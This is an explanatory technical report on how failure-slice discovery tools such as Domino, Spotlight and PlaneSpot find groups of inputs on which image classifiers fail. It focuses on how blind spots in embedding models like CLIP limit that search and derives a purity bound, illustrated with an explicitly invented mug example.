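# Failure-slice discovery tools and the blind spots of their embedding models

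## What a failure slice is and why the embedding matters

Failure-slice discovery tools search a trained model's errors for groups of inputs that share a recognisable property. Developers use them to learn where a model fails, not just how often. Many of these tools sort the inputs using an embedding, a numerical summary that a neural network computes for each input. In Domino, a tool from Stanford University, and in several later tools, that network is a second model, usually CLIP, unconnected to the one being audited.

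A case from chest radiography motivated much of this work. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the classifier reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of positive from negative cases. A radiologist reviewed the false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube clinicians commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains, and the AUC turned out to be 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80%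 of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The classifier did badly on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports signs that other classifiers also rely on drains, both in ChestX-ray14 and in a second dataset, CheXpert. It attributes a large part of a known performance gap between male and female patients to this reliance. The gap was significant when drains kept their natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not when the experimenters balanced them (p > 0.1).

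X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain form a failure slice: a group of inputs that share a property and on which the audited model, the one whose errors need explaining, does clearly worse. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give this a formal statement. Let S = 1 for inputs in the group and S = 0 for the rest, and let ℓ be a measure of performance such as accuracy. The model underperforms on the group if

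E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε,

where the margin ε depends on the application. In their own experiments with trained models they used accuracy and a margin of ten percentage points.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. A group containing all of a model's mistakes and nothing else has an error rate of 100%, yet it may contain nothing a developer could act on. A useful slice therefore also needs coherence, the degree to which its members share one property that a person can name. "Patients without chest drains" is coherent because a physician knows at once what it means. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, also warn about coherent groups that include only some of the images that share the property. If a model gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right, a tool that returns only the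 other 10% would suggest that the model fails on every such picture.

Drains could mislead the classifier because of concept ambiguity, which occurs when two or more concepts fit the training labels equally well but differ on other inputs. "Collapsed lung" and "chest drain" nearly meet this definition. A fifth of the positive test cases had no drain, but drains are easy to see, and a drain detector would get most of the positive cases right. The two concepts differ on collapsed lungs without a drain and on drains without a collapsed lung, so a model that has learned the wrong concept makes its errors there. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues deliberately create a similar situation in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They selected photographs of celebrities so that neckties and eyeglasses occurred together with a correlation of 0.8, and trained a model to detect neckties. The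 model correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only about half of those who wore glasses.

### Why the groups stay hidden

Many chest X-ray datasets have no column that records drains, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*. If they had one, finding the slice would take one line of code. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from the text of radiology reports, and nobody verified them image by image, according to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).

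Developers can add columns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall, and found that it detected 90.0% of the subtle ones. But adding the right column requires someone to anticipate the failure, and a new treatment may leave marks on images that no existing column records.

The alternative is to look at the mistakes. In the Domino walkthrough, an off-the-shelf classifier separates cars from other objects almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.77%) but still leaves 155 misclassified images to scroll through, with no obvious pattern. The radiologist noticed the pattern with the drains partly because drainless cases were so common among the misses, and could easily have overlooked a rarer group.

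Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They took the features that the classifier computes just before its output, grouped them with k-means clustering (an algorithm that gathers nearby points into a fixed number of groups), and compared a cluster with many errors to a cluster with few. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same procedure found little difference on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. Surgical hardware, which the researchers already knew to be an important subgroup, appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one. They concluded that such methods work only to the extent that the important subgroups are separated in the feature space, which is why the embedding matters.

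### What an embedding keeps

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an input, so that inputs it treats as similar lie close together. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) observes that most slice discovery methods (algorithms that take a model and labelled data and return candidate failure slices) treat a slice either as a region of an embedding space or as a combination of predefined attributes. A tool that looks for regions doesn't need a column in the data recording which X-rays show drains, but it does need the network to have placed X-rays with drains apart from those without, which depends on how the network was trained.

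Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, for every combination of an image with a text, more than a billion in all. The step then adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

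Under this objective, encoding a visual detail lowers the loss only if the detail helps match images with their own texts. If two photographs differ only in a detail that people hardly ever write about, their captions will be much alike, and ignoring the difference will barely increase the encoder's loss.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested this account in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They argue that because the image encoder has no access to the caption, it does best by giving most weight to whatever captions usually mention, typically the main object, and fewer dimensions or a smaller scale to the rest. They made synthetic pictures of digits that vary in colour, thickness and other factors, and trained five models on them, using captions that always named a different factor for each model. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always named. The bias depends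 on how often people name a thing when it is in the picture. Overall word frequency does not explain it: in LAION-2B, a large web dataset, attribute words outnumber object words, yet models of this type still tend to favour objects. Information given low weight can still be present in the embedding, however, and among the existing models they measured, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between the strength of the object bias and the ability to recognise attributes.

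In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible encoders depend only on the properties of an image that its text includes and reports correctly. A larger dataset with the same kind of captions does not help. However, the proof concerns a simplified objective, whose optimum may differ from that of CLIP's actual loss. A property that captions omit may also remain predictable from the embedding if it is correlated with one that they include. In simulations, omitted properties were unrecoverable when they varied independently of the others and partly recoverable when they did not.

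The second reservation matters a good deal for audits. An embedding might contain some information about drains even though its training texts never mentioned them, if patients with drains also differ in something the texts did mention.

Cai and colleagues also counted how often captions in LAION-400M, another web dataset, name various concepts. On average, each colour is named in 2.16% of captions and each form of image post-processing in 0.0118%. Because these are shares of all captions, they depend on both how often a thing occurs in the images and how often people mention it when it does.

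For medical images, Domino replaces CLIP with similar models trained on medical images and clinicians' text instead of web captions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. If so, an embedding trained on radiology reports would tend to underrepresent those findings.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, raise a broader objection that also applies to embeddings trained without text. They argue that deep networks learn to ignore nuisance variation, such as differences in how a machine acquired an image, and that some failures come from that variation. They therefore grouped X-rays by how their signal energy is spread over spatial frequencies. The audited classifiers' AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the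 same size and label balance. This is good evidence that frequency content is related to failure, but it does not by itself show that a given embedding would have missed the connection.

### Where an embedding enters an audit

An embedding can do four different jobs in an audit, and a gap in it does different damage in each.

The first is grouping the errors. Domino fits a statistical model to the embeddings, the labels and the audited model's predictions, and looks for regions where errors concentrate. If images with and without drains are mixed together in the embedding, the drainless failures may be scattered across groups that reflect something else, perhaps the angle of the X-ray. The labels and predictions add information that the embedding lacks, which can improve the grouping. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a competing tool, suggests that plain k-means did worse in its tests because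 it groups by embedding similarity alone and ignores errors.

Describing the groups is a separate step from finding them. Domino compares each group with candidate phrases in a shared embedding space for images and text, and returns the closest phrase. The description can be wrong even when the group is right, but a person who looks at the images may still see what they have in common.

Some tools use the embedding to retrieve sentences or images that match a suspected cause. According to the summary in *CASPER* (2026), LADDER compares the average embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images, retrieves sentences that express the difference, and then uses similarity in the shared embedding space to collect images that lack the attribute in question. Even if a person or a language model guesses the right attribute, such as "chest drain", the search could still return the wrong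 X-rays.

Finally, an evaluator may use an embedding to score the discovered slices. The Domino walkthrough instead uses the dataset's annotations to compute precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked members that belong to the true slice. An evaluator without annotations might measure a slice's coherence by how close its members lie in CLIP's embedding space. This score would favour groups whose members have similar CLIP embeddings, whether or not a person would find them similar. If CLIP embeddings had also been used to form the groups, a difference they fail to represent would lower neither the tool's confidence nor the score.

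A blind spot of an embedding is a difference between inputs that the embedding does not represent, or represents too weakly for a slice discovery method to use. The question is whether the method can still reveal such a difference. If two inputs have identical embeddings, no step that uses only the embeddings can tell them apart. But few audits use only embeddings, and embeddings rarely lose a difference completely.

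In the ethics statement of their 2022 paper, Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that a tool like Domino could give practitioners a false sense of security, and that embeddings trained on image-text pairs from the web may carry social biases into how slices are chosen and described. They asked which kinds of error a biased embedding might cause an audit to miss, and whether underrepresented groups or concepts are less likely to turn up as failing slices, but left both questions to future work.

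Plumb and colleagues use "blindspot" for a coherent set of images on which the audited model performs significantly worse, and Halimi and colleagues use "blind spots" in much the same way. This report calls such a set a failure slice and uses "blind spot" for a feature that the embedding represents poorly. The worrying case is when the two coincide, as when a classifier that fails on X-rays without drains is audited with an embedding that barely represents drains.

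## How the tools group and describe failures

Domino embeds the inputs, groups them and then describes the groups. It needs the audited model's predictions but not its internals, so it also works on models that a developer can reach only through an online interface.

### Groups from a mixture model

Eyuboglu and colleagues embedded photographs with CLIP as released. They expected it to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained two image-text models on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They trained another model on 6,254 recordings of brain activity paired with neurologists' reports. Such training assumes that the texts describe the inputs well enough and include possible correlates of the label, such as the patient's demographics.

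To run faster, Domino uses principal component analysis to compress embeddings with more than about 256 dimensions to 128. This method keeps the directions along which the data vary most, so it could discard a difference that CLIP represents if that difference accounts for little of the overall variation.

The second step finds the groups. A Gaussian mixture model treats a set of points as several overlapping clouds and estimates the centre, spread and size of each. Domino's version, which Eyuboglu and colleagues call error-aware, also takes in the true labels and the audited model's predictions. It assumes that every image belongs to one of a fixed number of candidate slices, and that each slice has its own cloud of embeddings, its own mix of labels and its own mix of predictions. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

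L(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ = 1) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ = 1) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ = 1)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ = 1)^γ

where i runs over the images and j over the candidate slices, of which there are 25. The terms have the following meanings:

- P(Sⱼ = 1) is the share of all images that belong to slice j.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ = 1) measures how well zᵢ, the embedding of image i, fits the cloud of slice j, which is a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance.
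- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ = 1) is the probability, within slice j, of the true label yᵢ.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ = 1) is the probability, within slice j, of the audited model's prediction ŷᵢ.
- φ stands for everything the fit has to estimate: the slice sizes, the means and covariances, and the label and prediction probabilities.
- γ is a weight that the user sets.

By multiplying the terms, Domino treats embedding, label and prediction as independent of one another within a slice. It fits the model by expectation-maximisation. It calculates the probability that each image belongs to each slice under the current estimates, then re-estimates every slice from the images, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps.

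The weight γ sets how much the errors count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 the last two terms equal 1, which leaves an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors. Suppose two slices are equally large, fit an image's embedding equally well and have the same mix of labels, but the audited model's prediction for the image has a probability of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. With γ = 1, the image is twice as likely to belong to the first slice. With γ = 10, the value in the published experiments, it is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as likely. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the audited model does not underperform on the slices.

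A simpler way to include the errors would be to add the audited model's loss to the embedding as an extra dimension and cluster as usual. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often missed the failure slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss, a problem the exponent γ prevents.

Expectation-maximisation can reach different answers depending on where it starts. Starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings gave slices that mixed different outcomes, such as false positives with true positives. Domino therefore starts from the confusion matrix, which sorts images by true and predicted label. A two-class problem has four cells, so each cell gets at least six of the 25 slices. Slices that share a cell initially differ only by a little random noise. Since the images in a cell have the same label and the same prediction, only the embedding can divide, for example, the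 missed collapsed lungs into several groups.

The audited model does well on some of the fitted slices. To find the ones where it does badly, Domino compares the mix of predictions in each slice with the mix of true labels, adds up the absolute differences over the classes, and returns the slices with the largest totals. If 90% of the images in a slice show a collapsed lung but the model predicts one in only 20%, the difference is 0.7 for each of the two classes, and the total is 1.4. The rule works only if each slice contains mainly one type of error. A slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives and no correct predictions would score zero because the errors cancel out.

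### From a group to a phrase

Domino's third step describes each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, weighted by how strongly each belongs, and subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the slice. It then compares the result with the embedding of every phrase on a fixed list and returns

argmaxₜ g(t) · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

where t is a phrase, g(t) is its embedding from the text encoder, and the two z̄ terms are the averages. The dot product is large when the phrase lies in the direction in which the slice departs from its class. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of misclassified cars would probably just be about cars.

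The list varies with the data. For photographs of celebrities, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote thirty templates with blanks, used the language model BERT to fill them in to make 100,000 phrases, and kept the 10,000 that BERT scored as most plausible. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For chest X-rays, they used 159,830 texts from physicians' reports.

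Domino returns the phrase with the highest dot product, even when nothing on the list fits. The ImageNet list has phrases for objects but none for an object's absence. The X-ray list limits descriptions to words that physicians wrote in their reports.

### One direction per class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also work in CLIP's embedding space. For each class, they look for a single direction along which the audited model's mistakes become more common, rather than for clusters. Their running example is a classifier that sorts faces into old and young. Its training data had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut and tended to fail on old women and young men.

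They embed held-out images of a class with CLIP, rescale the embeddings, and mark each image with cᵢ = +1 if the audited model classified it correctly and −1 if not. A linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary, then learns to predict these marks. It finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w · zᵢ + b)).

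The first term favours a wide gap between the two sets. The second penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the terms. Mistakes are usually rare, so training weights them more heavily to make them count as much overall as the correct cases. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and is the direction of failure. For any image, the value w · z + b indicates how far it lies from the boundary and on which side. Images with the most negative values should be hardest for the audited model. For the class "old", these images showed women, and those with the most positive values showed men.

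Captions go through the same classifier. Let r be the embedding of a generic caption such as "a photo of a person" and t the embedding of a more specific one, such as "a photo of an old woman". Jain and colleagues take the normalised difference

d = (t − r) / ‖t − r‖,

which stands for what the specific caption adds, and choose the caption whose d gets the most negative value from the SVM. Like Domino, they subtract something generic in order to isolate what is distinctive. But Domino compares phrases with the average of a group, which Jain and colleagues regard as a proxy, whereas their own method compares captions with the direction that separates errors from correct answers.

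The candidate captions for the faces combined three choices of adjective, three nouns and 33 endings, such as "who is wearing a hat", for a total of 297. The endings came from attributes that the dataset already records, and the nouns included "man" and "woman", so the correct explanation was already on the list. The experiment shows that the method can pick the right answer from a few hundred candidates, but not that a developer who didn't suspect gender was involved would have put that answer on the list.

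Jain and colleagues also measure how well the SVM predicts the audited model's mistakes on images left out of the SVM's training, a measure that Domino lacks. They treat a high score as a sign of a consistent failure, and in their experiments the score rose with the strength of the correlation they had built into the data. A low score is harder to interpret because the mistakes may follow no pattern, or they may follow one that a flat boundary in CLIP's embedding space cannot capture.

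To check what a direction means, Jain and colleagues generated new images. They rotated the CLIP embedding of a generic caption slightly along the direction of failure, then gave the result to an image generator that accepts CLIP embeddings in place of text. For cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, rotating towards the hard end produced white cats on grass, which matched the caption the method had chosen. The audited model did worse on the hard generated images than on generic ones. The researchers also tested the captions on existing photographs. They ranked the images in a class by how close their CLIP embeddings were to a caption and measured the model's accuracy on the closest ones. Both tests can show that a failure is real, but they rely on CLIP to select or steer the images, so neither is likely to expose a difference that CLIP misses.

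Using only one direction per class also limits the method. If the audited model fails on old women for one reason and on old people in hats for another, the SVM will either merge the two failures or mainly capture the stronger one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only the most prominent failure, and they leave separating multiple failures to future work.

The SVM found a clinically meaningful pattern in chest X-rays, even though Jain and colleagues used a general-purpose CLIP. Among X-rays without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the images the SVM flagged as likely errors were blurrier and darker, and many were taken with the beam entering from the front of the patient. Clinics prefer the beam to enter from the back, but this requires a patient who is well enough to stand. Images taken from the front made up 38% of the class, 55% of the images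 the audited model got wrong, and 60% of those the SVM flagged. Anyone with a column recording how each image was taken could therefore have seen most of the pattern in the errors alone. The SVM grouped images so that a person could notice the pattern without that column.

### Captions that produce new test images

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) relies mainly on text-to-image and image-to-text models. Its method needs no existing labelled image dataset, and it tests each explanation of a failure by generating new images that fit the explanation.

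The method of Wiles and colleagues begins with a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The image generator Imagen produces many pictures from it, and the audited classifier labels them. To exclude trivial mistakes, they count a failure only if none of the classifier's top three guesses is the correct class or a closely related one. The share of pictures that fail is the baseline failure rate.

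The method can then group the failures to save computation. Without grouping, it captions each failure separately. To group them, it first sorts the failures by the wrong answer the classifier gave, so that flies mistaken for bees go together. It can then group the pictures further by comparing their activations in a pretrained network. Wiles and colleagues do not say whether this network is CLIP or another model.

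A captioning model, Flamingo, then describes the failures. Wiles and colleagues show it three sample images with captions of four to seven short sentences, so it answers in the same style. To describe a group of images, the method collects the sentences from all their captions and builds one joint caption, adding at each step the sentence that makes the caption most probable for the whole group. A joint caption might describe a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred background.

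That caption is only a hypothesis, so the method tests it. Imagen produces new pictures from the caption, and the classifier labels those too. The hypothesis passes if

P(f(x) ≠ y | t, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y),

where f(x) is the classifier's answer for picture x, y is the correct class and t is the caption. The left side is the failure rate for pictures made from the caption, and the right side is the baseline. Finally, the method tries each sentence on its own and drops adjectives, looking for a shorter caption that still causes failures. For the fly, "it is on a flower" was enough. The share of pictures that the classifier took for bees rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%, roughly a 500-fold increase. Wiles and colleagues had drawn the classes in this demonstration at random but chosen the wrong answers to investigate, such as "bee", by hand.

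Wiles and colleagues note that bad clustering can hide failures, but the failures that pass the retest remain valid. If a poor embedding leads the grouping network to lump together failures with different causes, the joint caption may fit none of them. The new pictures will then fail no more often than the baseline, so the method will miss a failure rather than report a false one. Domino does not retest its slices, so a slice with a misleading phrase looks much like a slice with a correct one.

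However, the captioner and the generator also have blind spots. In one picture, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence. A person could see why at once, but the caption mentioned only the animal's colour, antennae and position, which was too little to recreate the failure. A method that relies on captions will tend to miss failures that are hard to put into words.

The generator limits which failures the search finds. For Persian cats mistaken for snow leopards, the search found "the background is green", which raised the rate of that mistake from 0.00022% to 0.0032%. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a Persian cat walking in snow, the rate was five times as high, at 0.016%. They attribute the search's failure to find this stronger cause to the generator's tendency to produce common scenes. The generator can also distort how common things are. They estimate that about one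 crayfish in 10,000 is blue, yet 9% of a sample of generated crayfish were. They conclude that the method can demonstrate failures but cannot prove that there are none.

The search also requires generating many pictures. Wiles and colleagues generated pictures until 20 had produced the mistake they were looking for, which took 9.1 million for Persian cats under the plain instruction.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) ask ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each class, such as deserts, caves and urban areas for a sea lion. CLIP then matches every misclassified image to the closest background listed for its class. They treat the most frequently matched backgrounds as the explanation of the failures. They then use the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of the class against those backgrounds,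 and retrain the last layer of the audited model on these pictures.

This method starts with the descriptions and uses them to form the groups. CLIP assigns each image a background from the list even when the image fails for an unrelated reason, just as Domino always returns a phrase. Chegini and Feizi also rank backgrounds by how often each occurs among the failures, without comparing that to how often it occurs among the images the model gets right. A background that is common in both sets could therefore look like a cause. Wiles and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each caption with a baseline.

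### Searching the audited model's own activations

Spotlight, GEORGE and PlaneSpot take their embeddings from the audited model instead of a second network, usually using the activations from the layer just before its output. The final layer computes the prediction from these activations, so any difference between two images that changes the prediction must also change the activations. For example, if a classifier relies on chest drains, its activations must reflect them, even though CLIP's embedding may largely omit them. Eyuboglu and colleagues make a similar argument about failures that arise from a correlation between the label and another feature of the image.

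The audited model's activations have weaknesses too. Jain and colleagues point out that a network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorised the few old women in it. New images of old women could then land elsewhere in its embedding space, so old women would no longer form a single group. A model may also fail on a rare type of input because it never learned to distinguish it from the common type, in which case its activations may mix the two. An embedding trained on other data does not inherit these problems from the audited model.

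Spotlight, published by d'Eon and colleagues in 2021, searches for one region of high loss at a time. As Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm places a Gaussian in the embedding space, gives more weight to images closer to its centre, and adjusts it to maximise the weighted loss. The region must cover a minimum share of the data, 2% in their tests, because otherwise it could shrink to a handful of the worst mistakes. It has the same width in every direction. Domino, which was inspired by Spotlight, lets the width differ between dimensions, so a slice can be narrow in the one dimension that matters and wide in the rest. Spotlight also uses only the size of the loss, which can be the same for a false positive and a false negative, so it may put both in one region.

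GEORGE, published by Sohoni and colleagues in 2020, searches within each class. It compresses the activations with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and then clusters the compressed activations. Plumb and colleagues note that it uses at most two UMAP dimensions and that the number varies by dataset.

PlaneSpot is based on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It takes the images of one class and reduces their activations to two dimensions with scvis, a method first used to identify cell types in biological data. It then adds a third number, the audited model's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight w. It clusters these triples with a Gaussian mixture model, using a statistical criterion that penalises needless complexity to choose the number of clusters. The weight w serves much the same purpose as γ in Domino. Because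 there are only two other dimensions, they are also less likely to outweigh the confidence.

PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 25 errors scores 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, which ranks it above a cluster of ten images that are all wrong, which scores 10. This favours failures that affect many images, whereas Domino's rule considers only how far the predictions in a slice depart from the labels, regardless of the slice's size. Because PlaneSpot clusters in two dimensions, a person can also plot the data and inspect it. However, reducing the data to two dimensions discards a great deal of information, and a difference that the audited model represents may be lost before clustering starts.

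These three tools return groups of images without descriptions, so a person has to work out what the images in each group share. This takes more effort than reading a phrase, but it removes one step where a gap in CLIP could mislead them.

The embedding can be chosen separately from the grouping algorithm. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared grouping algorithms, they gave Spotlight and GEORGE the same image-text embeddings as Domino. A result reported for "Spotlight" may therefore be based on the audited model's activations in one study and on CLIP embeddings in another.

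FACTS, short for First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice, uses both kinds of model. It first amplifies the model's reliance on spurious features, which accompany the label in the training data but aren't part of its meaning, and then clusters the images in CLIP space. The first stage should make the failures easier to find, since a lung classifier that depended even more on drains would miss more of the patients without them. But the second stage still works only if CLIP places those patients' images near one another.

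The other tools divide the work as follows.

| Tool | Model that supplies the grouping | Model that supplies the description | Source of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP, or a similar model trained on medical data; labels and predictions also count | The same model, matching slices to a fixed list of phrases | Existing labelled images |
| Method of Jain and colleagues | CLIP, with one linear classifier per class | CLIP, matching the direction to candidate captions | Existing images ranked by CLIP, and images generated from CLIP embeddings |
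| Method of Wiles and colleagues | An unnamed pretrained network (optional) | Flamingo | Imagen |
| Method of Chegini and Feizi | CLIP, which assigns a background to each failure | ChatGPT proposes the backgrounds and CLIP chooses | Existing labelled images; Stable Diffusion supplies images for retraining only |
| Spotlight | The audited model | None; a person inspects the images | Existing labelled images |
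| GEORGE | The audited model | None; a person inspects the images | Existing labelled images |
| PlaneSpot | The audited model | None; a person inspects the images | Existing labelled images |

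## What follows if an embedding does not represent a difference

Most of the tools in the table above sort images by an embedding together with the true labels or the audited model's predictions. If the embedding contains nothing about the property behind a failure, only the labels or predictions can separate the failing images from the rest, and simple arithmetic limits how well they can do it. The derivation below does not come from a published source, and the mugs in its examples are invented.

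### A limit on the purity of a slice

Let A = 1 for images with some hidden property, such as a mug handle that points left, and A = 0 for all other images. As before, z is an image's embedding, y its label and ŷ the audited model's prediction. Suppose A is independent of z within each cell of the confusion matrix. Among the mugs the model missed, for instance, those with the handle on the left would then have the same distribution of embeddings as the others.

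A slice is any rule s that decides from z, y and ŷ whether an image belongs (s = 1) or not (s = 0). Every such slice satisfies

P(A = 1 | s = 1) ≤ max_c P(A = 1 | c),

where c runs over the cells. No slice can contain a larger share of images with the property than the purest cell does.

To prove this, split the slice by cell and let w_c be the share of its members that come from cell c. Then

P(A = 1 | s = 1) = Σ_c w_c · P(A = 1 | c, s = 1).

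Inside a cell, the label and the prediction are fixed, so whether an image belongs to the slice depends only on z. Since A is independent of z within the cell, belonging to the slice does not change the probability that an image has the property: P(A = 1 | c, s = 1) = P(A = 1 | c). The purity of the slice is therefore a weighted average of the purities of the cells and cannot exceed the highest of them.

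The proof holds for any clustering algorithm, any number of slices and any value of γ, the weight that Domino gives to errors. It also covers partial membership, which Domino uses, if the weights w_c come from the membership probabilities.

In the formal definition that Eyuboglu and colleagues use, a tool succeeds if, for every true slice, it returns a slice whose precision for that true slice is above some threshold. The bound limits this precision. If the purest cell falls below the threshold, a tool whose embedding does not represent the difference can succeed only by luck.

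### Two collections of mugs

Suppose a classifier has to detect mugs, and an error is a mug it misses. In a first collection of 1,000 mugs, it misses 40% of the 500 with the handle on the left and 2% of the 500 with the handle on the right. In a second collection of 10,000 mugs, only 500 have the handle on the left. The classifier again misses 40% of those, but it also misses 10% of the other 9,500.

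| Collection and cell | Handle on the left | Other mugs | Share with the handle on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, missed | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| First, found | 300 | 490 | 38% |
| Second, missed | 200 | 950 | 17% |
| Second, found | 300 | 8,550 | 3% |

In the first collection, the plain list of errors is 95% pure, so a person who looks through it has a good chance of noticing the handles without the embedding. In the second collection, only 200 of the 1,150 errors have the handle on the left, and under the assumption above, no grouping by z can raise that share.

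The two collections differ because the odds of the property among the errors equal its odds in the whole collection multiplied by the ratio of the two error rates. In the first collection this gives 1 × 20, or 20 to 1. In the second it gives 1/19 × 4, or 4 to 19. A rare property stays a minority of the errors unless the model fails on it far more often than on the rest. Even if the classifier missed every mug with the handle on the left, these would make up only 500 of the 1,450 errors in the second collection, or 34%.

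The same arithmetic shows what a blind tool could score on a published benchmark. For some tests on everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated models that are wrong 60% of the time inside the planted slice and 25% of the time outside it, a ratio of 2.4. Their rare slices make up between 1% and 10% of a class. A tool that used only the labels and the predicted classes could reach a purity of 2% to 21%. Scores well above that would show that the embedding carried information about the slice.

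The ceiling is higher for their correlation slices, in which the label disagrees with a feature that usually accompanies it. If the label and the feature each occur in half of the images, these slices make up 40% of a class at the weakest correlation they used, which gives a ceiling of 62%, and 10% at the strongest, which gives a ceiling of 21%. This may partly explain why, in their tests, sorting images by the confusion matrix alone beat Domino on correlation slices.

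A benchmark score can also exceed the ceiling by chance. Domino starts with at least six slices in each cell of a two-class problem. If six slices each showed ten random errors from the second collection, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one had four or more mugs with the handle on the left, and about a 10% chance that one had five or more. An evaluator who scores only the best-matching slice, as Eyuboglu and colleagues do, will sometimes credit the tool with a chance result.

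PlaneSpot also uses the audited model's confidence, which divides the errors more finely than the confusion matrix does. The bound still holds, but each level of confidence counts as a separate cell. If the classifier were especially unsure about mugs with the handle on the left, the least confident errors could have a purity well above 17%.

### Why the description fails even when the grouping succeeds

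A tool that returned the missed mugs in the first collection as a single slice would do well on a benchmark, because on average 95% of the slice's members would have the handle on the left. The slice's automatic description would still not identify the cause.

Domino looks for the phrase that best matches the difference between the average embedding of the slice and that of the class. By assumption, missed mugs with the handle on the left have the same expected embedding as other missed mugs. Replacing the 200 left-handled mugs in the slice with missed mugs that have the handle on the right would therefore change the average only by sampling noise, so the phrase cannot depend on which side the handle is on.

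If the misses depend only on the handle and on chance, the missed mugs have the same expected embedding as mugs in general. The difference between the two average embeddings is then only noise, and Domino returns whichever phrase is closest to it. The method of Jain and colleagues would fail more visibly, because the linear classifier it uses to predict misses from the embeddings would score near chance on new images.

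A person looking at the images can see a difference that the embedding does not represent. In a random sample of ten misses from the first collection, the chance that all ten mugs have the handle on the left is about 61%, compared with about one in 1,000 for ten mugs drawn from the whole collection. But the tool may make this pattern harder to see by dividing the misses into groups such as white mugs and mugs on desks, each with the same 95% share of left handles. Someone who sees ten white mugs in a group labelled "white mug" may not look for another pattern.

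In the second collection, the phrase fails for the same reason, and looking at the images helps less. A sample of ten misses would typically contain one or two mugs with the handle on the left. A developer who counted would find the handle on the left in 17% of the missed mugs and 3% of the found ones, a clear difference in a collection this large. But the developer would have to suspect that handle position mattered before deciding to count.

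### Errors with another cause

The bound assumes that A is independent of z among images with the same label and prediction. This assumption can fail even when the embedding carries no information about A across all mugs.

Suppose that 10% of the photographs in the second collection are dark, regardless of where the handle is, and that the classifier misses every mug in them. These photographs account for all 950 misses among the other mugs. Of the 500 mugs with the handle on the left, 50 are in dark photographs. If the classifier also misses a third of the remaining 450, it misses 200 in total, as before.

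Now suppose the embedding represents darkness but not handles. A tool can use it to split the 1,150 misses into 1,000 dark photographs and 150 bright ones. Every mug in the bright group has its handle on the left. The overall counts are the same as before, but the purity of the purest possible slice rises from 17% to 100% because the tool can now separate out the errors caused by darkness.

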